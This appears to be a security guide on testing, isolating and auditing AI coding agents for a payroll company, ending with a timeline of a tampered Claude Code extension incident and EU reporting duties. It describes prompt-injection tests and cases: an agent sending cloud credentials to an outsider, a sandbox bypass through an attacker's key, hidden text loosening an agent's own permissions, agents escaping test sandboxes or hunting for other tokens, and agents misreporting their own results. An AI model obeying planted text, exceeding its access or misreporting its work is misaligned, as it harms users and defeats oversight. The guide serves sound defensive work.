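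The isolation has to hold against the agent as well as outsiders. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI software repository Hugging Face to complete a task, according to The Straits Times. A company testing a commercial coding agent runs a much smaller risk than a laboratory testing unreleased models, but it should still enforce the limits outside the agent, in the network and the operating system.

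Isolating the test machine makes the test less realistic. With no network access, most installations fail halfway, so the testers never see what the agent does after a successful one. A local registry with a few dozen packages solves most of this problem.

### Running ordinary and hostile cases

Ordinary cases are tasks the programmers would give the agent, such as the overtime fix, with no attacker involved. They show whether the agent is useful and whether it oversteps. IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI recommends that organisations test before deployment how accurately agents carry out tasks, whether they follow policy and how they use tools.

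Hostile cases add an outsider's text to the same tasks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker’s Shell*, trace the problem to coding assistants' reliance on unvetted outside material. Across these cases, testers should therefore plant instructions in every kind of outside material the payroll agent reads, including what its MCP servers return, and write them so that obeying them triggers one of the forbidden outcomes.

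It helps to run each task with and without the planted text. If the agent accesses the key file in 4% of runs either way, the planted text is probably not the cause and the agent reads too much.

Some hostile cases should be in other human languages if the company uses code from abroad. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and its foreign counterparts have jointly tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* presents the exercise as a step towards a common approach to testing in many languages.

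The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* reports a warning from Singapore's November advisory that agents may behave inconsistently even on similar tasks. The payroll company should therefore repeat each test case, perhaps ten times, and also vary the wording.

An agent that refuses every task would pass every hostile case, so the company should report both the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed and the share of hostile runs that ended in a forbidden outcome.

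### Counting: what 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the company makes 300 hostile runs and sees no failure. The agent's failure rate could still be about 1%.

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is about 5%, and it is lower for higher failure rates. So 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

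An agent that fails on 1% of hostile texts has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of failing at least once in 50 exposures. The next table gives the same calculation for other test sizes.

| Runs with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one failure in 50 exposures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
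| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

These are upper limits, and the true failure rate may be far lower, since an agent that never fails would also produce 300 clean runs.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble what the agent will encounter later. Running ten planted texts 30 times each gives 300 runs, but an agent that resists all ten could still obey an eleventh every time. If the company wants to know about attacks in general, it would learn more by using the 300 runs to test 100 texts three times each. Repetition is better for learning whether the agent occasionally fails on one dangerous case.

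Runs that crash, or that stop before the agent reaches the planted text, do not count as passes. The company should list them separately and leave them out of the 300.

Comparing two agents takes more runs than most buyers expect. A buyer might see no failures in 300 runs of one agent and three in 300 runs of another. If the two were equally safe, all three failures would come from the same agent about a quarter of the time. These results give the buyer very little evidence about which agent is safer, so the buyer should choose on other grounds, such as which agent lets the buyer remove more permissions.

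### Deciding, and who should do the testing

The company should also set its pass mark before testing. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends deciding how much to test and what thresholds to use based on the particular system's risks. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, the older kit for chatbots and similar programs, includes guidance on which scores are good enough. The payroll company can't simply adopt a published figure, because a 1% failure rate could do more harm in an agent that holds the publishing key than in one that edits a draft.

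A sensible rule would treat the outcomes in the table differently. A single leaked decoy key or unrequested release could be enough to refuse approval of the agent as configured. A few unapproved packages might lead to narrower settings and another test. If removing a permission would make an outcome impossible, the company should do that first instead of looking for an agent that scores slightly better. Whoever approves the agent should sign for a named version and settings, with an expiry date.

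Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, told Parliament in October that safeguards should increase with the potential harm. Stronger safeguards could include more rigorous testing and independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. The company's own test is probably enough for an agent confined to a copy of the code on an isolated machine, but an outside tester is worth the money for one that runs in the release pipeline.

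Finding a competent tester has been difficult. Participants in a 2025 pilot asked for an accreditation framework, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026, and on 14 October IMDA named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The assessment covers a firm's testing competence, track record, capacity to deliver and finances.

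Accreditation lasts one year and covers only specific kinds of testing. AsiaOne reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said it does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. A firm that is good at finding biased answers in a chatbot may never have tested an agent that installs packages. The payroll company should ask which competences the firm's accreditation covers and whether it has tested agents that run commands. The scheme assesses testers, so hiring an accredited firm does not mean the vendor's agent is approved. The buyer still needs the test report, including the agent version, test cases, number of runs and failures.

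### Repeating the test after updates

A change to any item in the recorded configuration can change the result. Repeating the full test after every change would be expensive, and vendors may release updates every few days. The company can run a small set of cases automatically every night and repeat the full test only for new models and new permissions.

The small set will detect only large changes. With 20 runs a night, an agent whose failure rate jumps to 50% will fail almost at once, but an agent that now fails 2% of the time will still pass every run on about two nights in three. The company can combine results over several weeks to detect smaller changes, but only from nights when the model and settings were the same. That is hard to confirm with hosted models because a provider can change the model without changing its name. The company may want to ask the vendor whether customers can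 choose a fixed model version and how long it will remain available.

The company should also write new test cases regularly. Well-known cases end up in vendors' own tests and possibly in training data, so an agent may learn to resist those texts without becoming much harder to mislead with other texts.

### What a scan of real settings found

Part of the first job can be done without running the agent, because a program can read the settings files. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) did this for 3,171 public GitHub repositories. They use "harness" for the files that configure an agent, such as instructions, lists of MCP servers, and skills, which are packaged instructions an agent can load for a particular job. Of the repositories, 2,660 were working setups that combined at least two kinds of component, and 511 were collections of skills.

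The scanner flagged 409 of the 2,660 setups (15.4%) for at least one of two security problems. The more common was an MCP server package with no fixed version, so the same file could start different code later. It appeared in 260 setups, or 24.5% of those that configured MCP servers. The other problem was advance approval for a broad class of commands, such as any Python program. These approvals appeared in settings files in 67 setups and in skills in 101.

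A flagged file doesn't mean that an attack would work, because the scan covers only what the files declare. It does not show whether anyone loaded them, which credentials were within reach, or whether a company policy overrode them. Kapner and colleagues searched for repositories that advertise agent tooling, so the 15.4% does not describe all projects, and private company settings may be tighter or looser. They did not measure how many problems the scanner missed.

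Anyone building such a check can learn from an early mistake in the scanner, which treated advance approval for the file-search command "find" as permission to run anything, because "find" can start other programs. A second program, written to check the scanner, made the same assumption. According to Claude Code's documentation, a broad approval for "find" does not cover the forms that run or delete things, and correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. According to the paper, Claude Code also stopped honouring project settings that turn off all permission prompts from version 2.1.257, so two programmers with identical settings files could have different protection depending on whether they had updated.

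A scan like this is the cheapest test available to the payroll company. The company can check every project in an afternoon and pin the versions of its MCP packages before it pays for any runs. The researchers have published their scanner, but the company would need to confirm that the scanner's rules match the agent versions on its machines.

### Whether agents check packages before installing them

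Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether coding agents read package signatures, build records and SBOMs without being asked to. Shan registered the design in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing the measure after seeing the data.

The test used six open-source research programs, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing. Shan made nine versions of each. One was unmodified, and four each added one signal: an SBOM, a signed release, a build attestation, or a statement of the project's official channels. Two had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, as a hijacked release might. Another had all four signals, and the last reproduced contradictions in the project's own metadata. Three models were asked to install the software from these versions, either in a harness that ran commands directly or in one that asked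 for approval first. Each trial ran in its own container without network access, and Shan scored it from the container's logs.

In 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%), the agent opened one of the signals before deciding whether to install. The agents never ran a command to verify a signal. Adding signals made no measurable difference, and the agents could not notice a wrong issuer because they never reached the step that would reveal it.

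All nine cases came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, in 360 trials. Shan also ran fewer trials on three stronger models. Claude Fable 5 opened nothing in 50 trials, GPT-5.6 opened nothing in 72, and Kimi-K2.6 opened a signal once in 72. Paying for a more capable model did not help, but with only 50 trials, Fable 5's true rate could be as high as 7.1% by Shan's formula.

The harness that asked for approval did no better, with 3 cases in 960 trials compared with 6 in 960 for the other harness. A script approved all 4,498 requests, so the comparison shows only that the approval requests did not prompt the agent to check. A programmer who reads each request might refuse some, but one who approves everything by habit would behave much like the script.

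The result has clear limits. The agents installed from a local copy and could not reach a public registry or signature log, so most installation commands failed because other packages were missing. The programs are specialised, Shan rather than the original projects supplied the signals, and each harness used a single prompt. Many human programmers also install packages without opening an attestation, and since Shan did not test any for comparison, the study gives no reason to think agents are worse.

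It does show that the payroll company cannot assume its agent will check the date package just because the package's publisher supplies the evidence. Shan concludes that the harness should verify packages before every installation, whatever the model does. The numbers support this conclusion well, though Shan has not yet tested such a harness. The company could add a test case of its own by putting a package with a wrong signature in the test registry and seeing whether anything stops the installation.

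Shan also cites an earlier experiment by Bagmar and Saraf, who tested seven models in four harnesses against 12 attack scenarios during installation. No combination of model and harness detected a package version with known vulnerabilities. Whether an agent noticed an attack depended on the model and the harness together, which is a good reason to distrust a vendor's test of the model alone.

In Shan's study, a trial cost about 10 cents with Sonnet 5 and about a dollar with Fable 5, so 300 trials of that length would cost roughly $30 or $300. The payroll company's tasks would take longer and cost more, but its larger expense will be the staff who write cases and read logs. Incomplete runs also need their own column in the results. Sonnet 5 ended 156 of its 360 trials by running out of turns or producing output the harness could not read. Shan kept those trials in the count, which suits a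 study of whether agents open files, but in a test of whether an agent obeys hostile text, they could look like resistance.

### Hijacking tests and attackers who adapt

In January 2025 NIST's AI centre reported that prompt injection attacks developed for its tests hijacked agents 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the baseline attacks from an existing test. Vendors have since replaced the models of that period, so neither figure describes a current agent, but the gap shows how much a buyer could underestimate an agent's vulnerability to new attacks by testing it only with existing ones.

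That comparison should change how the payroll company interprets its own 300 runs. The 1% limit applies to attacks like those in the test, not to an attacker who studies the agent and changes the text until it works. Repeating the old cases, however many times, doesn't measure that risk. The testers should therefore spend part of their time attacking the agent freely, using what they learn from each failed attempt, and report those results separately. If two skilled people fail to break the agent in a week, the company has some evidence about this kind of attacker that the fixed cases could not provide.

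Attackers can also try more than once. Against the agent that fails once in 100 runs, an outsider who gets 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Filing 300 bug reports in a public project takes little effort. Where strangers can feed an agent unlimited text, as they could with Cline's bug-sorting agent, a failure rate that looks acceptable per attempt gives little protection. In that case, limiting how many outside texts the agent reads, or what it can do while reading them, matters more than a better test score.

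Public competitions bring in far more attackers than any one company can hire. NIST's AI centre took part in one with the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute that drew more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models. The average was over 19,000 attempts per model, about 60 times the payroll company's 300. The failure rate depends on how many attempts succeeded and how hard the organisers made the tasks, so it can't be judged from the total number of attempts. But competitors keep changing their approach, so their attempts are closer to what a determined attacker would do.

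A competition tests particular models with the organisers' tools and tasks, so a good result quoted by a vendor is evidence about the model. The buyer should ask which harness and settings the model ran with, then run its own test cases on its own configuration.

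## Limiting an agent and keeping proof of what it did

Even an agent that did well in testing will sometimes follow instructions in text it should ignore, or do more than its user asked. The payroll company therefore needs limits that still hold when the agent fails, and records of what it did. Many products include some of these measures, but a few are off by default, and the evidence that they work is uneven.

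### Isolation in a sandbox or on a separate machine

A sandbox is a restricted area in which the operating system stops a program from reaching files or network addresses outside a set list. The block does not depend on the model, so it works the same way whether an attacker, a hidden instruction or a mistake caused the attempt.

The sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. A misled agent with open network access could send the programmer's keys to an outsider, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox and get back onto the network.

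In a test Anthropic ran on its own staff in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt for Claude Code that looked like routine setup work but included a step telling the agent to read the file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the connection or making the credentials file unreadable to the agent would have stopped the transfer.

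Agents differ in how much isolation they include. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found in July that Codex had the most thorough sandbox, that Claude Code's was optional and that Mistral Vibe had none. Codex also keeps its own settings read-only inside folders the agent may otherwise change. This would block the trick used on Kilo Code, in which hidden text led the agent to loosen its own permissions.

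A sandbox that an agent applies to its own commands does not protect the user if an attacker replaces the agent. The malicious Claude Code extension of October 2026, which Thoughtworks says may have affected up to 5,000 users, tried to install a backdoor on programmers' machines. Containing it would have required isolating the whole editor, for example on a separate machine.

The hospital's finance office needs stronger isolation than its programmers do, because a clerk cannot judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and access only to the folders the user selects. Anthropic later moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because some need programs on the real computer. The hospital must therefore vet each of those servers like any other software it installs.

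Allowed network addresses are another weak point. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service, so its sandbox permits that address. In a case an outsider reported, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the sandbox allowed it. Anthropic now rejects any key other than the session's own. A company that allows GitHub faces the same problem, since the Nx attackers posted what they stole in public GitHub repositories.

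Companies can also isolate an agent themselves. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes Terok, free software that runs Claude Code, Codex and several other agents. Terok gives each task its own container, an isolated environment that shares the host's operating-system kernel, and blocks outgoing connections unless the user allows them. The paper reports no measurements of how well Terok stops attacks or how much it slows work. It also assumes that the agent cannot break out of the container, although Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

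### What isolation costs

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 89 programming tasks under three increasingly strict policies: no restrictions, no administrator rights, and a mostly read-only system with access to little more than 205 approved web domains. Under the strictest policy, every agent solved fewer tasks, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost 16% to 167% more to run. In a closer look at two tasks, almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code.

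The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and most of that drop appeared as soon as the agents lost administrator rights. On the 50 tasks whose published solution still worked under the policy, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and their costs rose by about 14%.

The overtime fix probably belongs with those 50, as long as the package registry is on the approved list. The company can easily check by running its normal build under the restrictions before it involves an agent. But the study does not show how much hiding files would interfere with an agent's work, because its strictest policy left every file readable. It also did not test whether the restrictions stop attacks.

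### Short-lived, narrow credentials

An agent cannot leak a key it never receives, so Terok keeps keys in a vault outside the container, and a separate program adds the real key to each request on its way out. This includes the key used to bill model usage, which Vyskočil and colleagues write must be hidden from "precisely that software component that is supposed to use it". Claude Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a token for one session, which the company can cancel without affecting the user.

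A vault prevents theft of a key, but a misled agent can still send harmful requests that carry it. Each credential should therefore permit as little as possible. For the overtime job, the company could issue a token that can only open change requests in one repository and expires that evening.

Narrow credentials also help when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. Such a search would find little on a laptop with few long-lived keys.

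The best evidence for this measure comes from thefts such as the one at Drift, where stolen tokens never expired. Expiry dates help less if malicious code can request new tokens, as the code in Microsoft's Agent Framework tried to do. The main drawbacks are that separate tokens take work to set up and some tasks stop halfway when a token expires.

### Human approval, and approval without reading

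Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them. To check, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less about the damage, but programmers who see dozens of prompts a day probably get careless too.

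Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model that checks actions before they run. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and adding the testers' own review would have blocked only six more. It has been the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans since August, and administrators can turn it off.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and some of its other results are less favourable:

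- In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent, such as treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared code history.
- Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the check with invented cases. After improvements, it still missed 7% of them.
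- Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models and had no success with auto mode on. Without any checks, the success rate was only 0.09%, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of that resistance.

The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which is a low price. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

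People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans and 3% of single permission requests. Many of those plan rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people read the plans. The payroll company could ask a programmer to approve the plan and the finished change, and leave individual commands to the sandbox and the automatic check. Prompts would appear only before rare, serious steps such as deleting a database, which is also what Australia's manual requires.

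### Approved lists, fixed versions and waiting periods

An approved list limits which packages, extensions, skills and MCP servers an agent may install. It also has to cover indirect dependencies. Help Net Security's *ENISA advisory examines package manager security risks* notes that a single install command can bring in layers of code that nobody on the team has reviewed.

A list of approved packages doesn't help when a package on it turns malicious, so companies also pin each package to a specific version. They should pin by hash, because the Trivy attackers redirected existing version labels to their own code. Pinning cannot protect against a remote MCP server, because its operator can change it at any time. Anthropic advises testing remote tools from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first.

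Waiting before installing a new release takes little effort and would often have worked. The bad releases of LiteLLM, Nx, Cline, Trivy, Microsoft's Agent Framework and the Claude Code extension were each available for about 12 hours or less, so a company that waited one day would have avoided all of them. These cases make waiting look more effective than it is, because attacks that are discovered quickly are easier to count. Customers installed the malicious SolarWinds updates for months before anyone noticed. Waiting also depends on somebody else examining the release in the meantime.

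A review period also slows security fixes. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reports that 45% of IT service providers in an EU survey took more than three months to patch critical systems, while attackers can move within days. One extra day adds little to such a delay, but it matters when attackers are already using the flaw. Thoughtworks therefore recommends a short review period with a faster process for urgent, verified patches.

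Skills need particular care because some marketplaces publish them without review. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a count of 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on OpenClaw's marketplace in early 2026, about 12%. A scan of 98,380 skills across several platforms confirmed only 157 as malicious, or 0.16%, so the risk depends heavily on where a skill comes from.

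Bhardwaj's SkillFortify reads a skill without running it and checks whether the skill could access more than it declares. Bhardwaj tested it on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It raised no false alarms, and its reported score implies that it missed 20 of the 270 malicious skills. Bhardwaj also assembled the test collection, so the scanner may do worse on skills from elsewhere. Its analysis of how data moves through a skill caught nothing that matching known patterns had missed, although Bhardwaj describes the approach as stronger than pattern matching. Bhardwaj has only designed the part that would enforce a skill's limits while it runs, and left signing for a later version.

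### A separate decision to publish

The agent that writes the overtime fix should not be able to release it. The agent should open a change request, a colleague should approve it, and a separate build job should publish the result with credentials the agent never has. Eurasia Review notes that GitHub's cloud agent separates proposing code from approving and merging it.

The separation is useful even without an attacker. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that controls its own release status could mark its work as successful, leave out failed checks or choose which results to report. The company should therefore have a separate program run the tests and record the outcome.

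Terok builds this separation into the programmer's machine. Its agent sends changes to a private copy of the repository, where they stay until the programmer forwards them to the shared one. She can check the finished result without following every step.

A separation like this failed at Cline because the bug-sorting agent and the release job shared storage. The payroll company should check for shared storage. It should also keep the credentials used for publishing out of the job that tests new change requests, because that job runs code nobody has approved yet.

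The main drawback is the time it takes reviewers. Vyskočil and colleagues cite a study of more than 33,000 agent-written change requests, which found that human effort was growing, especially for thorough security reviews. A tired reviewer can approve a large change as carelessly as a single prompt. Eurasia Review suggests letting routine releases proceed under a preset policy and reserving separate approval for high-impact exceptions, which seems a sensible use of reviewers' limited attention.

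### Signed provenance and the SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sorts provenance records into three build levels, each harder to forge than the one below.

| Build level | What the software producer does | What it adds for the payroll software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishes a record of how it built the package | Helps to catch mistakes such as building from the wrong version, but an attacker can easily forge it |
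| 2 | Uses a hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Reveals a package that someone altered after the build |
| 3 | Uses a service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Stops a compromised build job from forging its record or interfering with another build |

An older draft of SLSA had a fourth build level, and Bhardwaj still uses a four-level scale, so a buyer who hears "level 4" should ask which version the vendor means. Version 1.2 also has separate levels for source code, the highest of which requires two trusted people to agree to each change on protected branches. An agent is not a person, so a programmer who approves her own agent's work counts as only one of the two.

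Whoever checks a record has to confirm that its signature is valid, that the package's hash matches the record, and that the build service and source repository are the expected ones. Shan proposed that the harness do this, but the internal mirror that agents install packages from could do it too.

### Whether a valid signature proves anything useful

As critics point out, a signature shows where software came from but not whether it is safe. The compromised SolarWinds updates were signed, and the 84 malicious packages had valid provenance. Signatures also can't prevent accidental harm from a genuine update, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed systems around the world in 2024.

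Provenance does help against another common attack, in which someone steals a publishing token and uploads a package from elsewhere. Such a package has no valid record from the genuine pipeline, which is how Nx noticed its malicious versions. If npm or Nx's customers had refused packages without the expected record, the theft would have done far less damage. Requiring provenance would not stop an attacker who controls the pipeline or gets a harmful change past a reviewer, so the payroll company should require it and still wait a day, test the package and run it in a sandbox.

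Attackers can also exploit an old signature by offering a genuine earlier version whose flaws are public. Draft advice on secure update mechanisms from ENISA (2026), the EU's cyber security agency, tells manufacturers to put expiry dates and version counters in signed update information so that products reject anything out of date. ENISA published the draft in May, took comments until 10 July according to OpenSSF's *Updates from Europe* (2026), and issued the final advisory on 4 November.

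The draft's other measures match the ones above. It advises manufacturers to build in isolated environments, keep signing keys in dedicated hardware, set approval steps for releases, have different people handle high-impact releases, and make sure a failed update can be reversed. The advice is not law, and following it gives no presumption that a product complies with the Cyber Resilience Act. The draft illustrates its measures with an imaginary thermostat and does not test them. A company choosing an agent can best use the draft as a list of questions about how the vendor protects its updates.

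### Recording which agent made a change, and from what parts

The SLSA build levels do not require a record of who or what wrote the code, but the payroll company can add one. ENISA's draft suggests signed statements about individual steps in making software. One of these could name the agent and its version, the model, the programmer who set the task and the colleague who approved the change. The harness or the code-hosting service should write this statement, because a misled agent could leave its own name out.

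A product's bill of materials leaves out the agent that helped write the product, but a second list can describe the agent's model, harness version, skills and MCP servers. CycloneDX, a common format for such lists, now covers AI components, and SkillFortify generates a list of skills in that format. MCPShield, another tool that Bhardwaj surveys, records hashes of MCP server settings so that later changes can be detected.

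These lists have gaps. An MCP server declares what its tools take in and return, but not what the server can do, so one described as searching files may also run commands. A company also cannot hash a model or server that runs on somebody else's computers, so it can only record the name and date and repeat its tests.

### Activity logs

A useful log records the agent's commands, file access, network connections and approvals under the agent's own identity, and is stored where the agent cannot change it. Terok's firewall, for instance, keeps a detailed record of connections.

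Anthropic points out that when hidden text has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. An investigator would also need to see what the agent read just before, so the company should store that too. Because this fuller log may contain sensitive data such as salary records, the company should keep it only for a limited time.

Isolation makes monitoring harder. Security software on the hospital's computers cannot see inside Cowork's virtual machine, and administrators can retrieve its event logs only afterwards. A hospital that depends on live alerts has to decide whether isolation matters more than those alerts. Thoughtworks recommends combining signals from laptops, code repositories and cloud services. For example, an unfamiliar program on a laptop is more alarming if someone then copies dozens of repositories using the same account. Thoughtworks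 gives no figures on how many attacks this catches.

### Which measure helps with which failure

| Measure | An attacker replaces the tool | An outsider misleads the agent | The agent oversteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or separate machine | Helps only if the whole tool runs inside | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Leave less to steal | Leave less to steal or misuse | Put fewer systems within reach |
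| Approval prompts and automatic checks | Little help, since malicious code need not ask | Stop some actions | Stop some actions |
| Approved lists, fixed versions, waiting | Strongest protection | Keep out some hostile skills and servers | No help |
| Separate decision to publish | Protects customers but not the laptop | Protects customers if the reviewer reads the change | Prevents unrequested releases |
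| Signed provenance | Exposes packages from outside the genuine pipeline | No help | No help |
| Bill of materials for the agent | Shows who has the bad version | Shows which skills and servers were in use | Little help |
| Activity logs | Help to trace the damage | Help if they include what the agent read | Separate the agent's actions from the employee's |

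## Responding to a compromised agent: reporting duties and gaps between the rules

Even with these limits in place, an attacker may compromise an agent on the payroll company's machines. The company then has to contain the damage and work out whom to tell, sometimes within hours. The malicious Claude Code extension of October 2026 is a useful case because the companies involved have explained most of what happened and because the reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act had begun seven weeks earlier.

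### What happened on 29 October 2026

Cursor, which SpaceX owns, makes a code editor and runs a marketplace for extensions. The marketplace supplied altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reported the same figures a day later. Cursor has since described them as users who requested certain stored copies and "potentially" received a bad one. The figure is therefore an upper limit on installations and does not show how many machines the attacker entered.

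The security company Phorion's separate analysis, *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026), describes extra code at the start of an otherwise normal program, which ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the computer through SSH, the standard system for remote login. It then tried to open a tunnel from the laptop to the attacker's server so the attacker could get back in. Separate scripts retried the connection about once a minute, even after the user closed the editor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) adds that the code sent out the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys or passwords. The attacker could use those names to tell which laptops were worth returning to.

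The last step failed on many machines. On Macs, the code tried to check whether remote login was off, but it lacked the administrator rights to do so, received an error message and continued as if remote login were already on. Cursor concluded that the attacker could not have logged in to most Windows and Mac computers. Hall notes that the planted key would still work on a Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login.

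Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft found the same key, tunnel and restart scripts in its own analysis. Microsoft also said Anthropic had confirmed that its own systems had not been breached.

Early reports got the source wrong. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) blamed Open VSX, a public marketplace that Cursor also uses, and raised the possibility that someone had compromised an Anthropic employee's publishing account. Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026) reports that Cursor later cleared both Open VSX and Anthropic's extension.

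Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, explained that an attacker had obtained an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs AI models for other companies. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker then used the key to open a storage area with records of old coding sessions, some of which contained customers' credentials. With those credentials, the attacker reached Cursor's internal business tools and obtained further credentials, including one that allowed writing to the marketplace's store of extensions. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor noticed the intrusion, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced exposed credentials, but the attacker already held the one that could publish extensions. Aqua Security made a similar mistake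 after the first Trivy break-in.

Fireworks was slow to warn its customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that it discovered one breach on 6 October and suffered a second on 23 and 24 October. Another customer, the software company Notion, heard on the evening of 2 November. UA.NEWS's *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the incident first seemed to involve only synthetic test data, that Fireworks warned of real customer records on 6 November, and that the final list came on 8 November. A company that waits for its supplier's final account before acting can lose nearly a week.

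Uninstalling the extension does not clean a machine, because the restart scripts remain. Cursor advises users to isolate the computer, remove the planted key and scripts, consider rebuilding the machine, and use a different computer they trust to replace every credential the compromised one could reach. The payroll company should copy the disk and the login records before running any clean-up script, because the script deletes evidence the company will need for its reports.

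### The reporting deadlines

Four EU laws could require a report about such an attack, and each has its own trigger.

| Law | Trigger | First report | Second report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaw | Manufacturer learns that an attacker has exploited a vulnerability in its product | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
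| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | Manufacturer learns of a severe incident affecting its product's security | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the second report |
| NIS2 | Covered organisation learns of a significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the second report |
| DORA | Financial firm classifies an incident as major | 4 hours after classification, and normally within 24 hours of learning of the incident | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the second report |
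| Data protection law (GDPR) | Organisation responsible for personal data learns of a breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Further details as they emerge | None |

Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go through a single platform to ENISA and a national incident response team. For a German company, NIS2 reports go to an office that BSI runs with the federal civil protection agency, and DORA reports go to BaFin, the financial regulator. A private company sends data breach reports to the data protection authority of the German state where it is based.

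Under Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, an incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in a product or on its users' systems. A manufacturer may therefore have to report before any customer suffers harm. It must also tell affected users what has happened and, where necessary, what they can do about it. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

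### Hour by hour at the payroll company

Suppose the payroll company is German and employs 120 developers. It hosts payroll for a bank, which makes it a cloud provider under NIS2, and it sells an installed version to the hospital and to a US agency. Three of its developers use Cursor, and each of their editors installs the malicious extension. One of the three had turned on remote login on his Mac months earlier.

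Germany was eight hours ahead of California that week instead of the usual nine, because Europe had already put its clocks back. All times below are in German time.

| Time | Event | Deadline that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 29 Oct, 10:27 | The malicious extension becomes available, and the three editors install it during the day | None, because the company doesn't know |
| 17:40 | The attacker logs in to the Mac and copies two keys, one for the release pipeline and one for the hosted payroll service | None yet |
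| 21:35 | Cursor removes the extension | None for the company |
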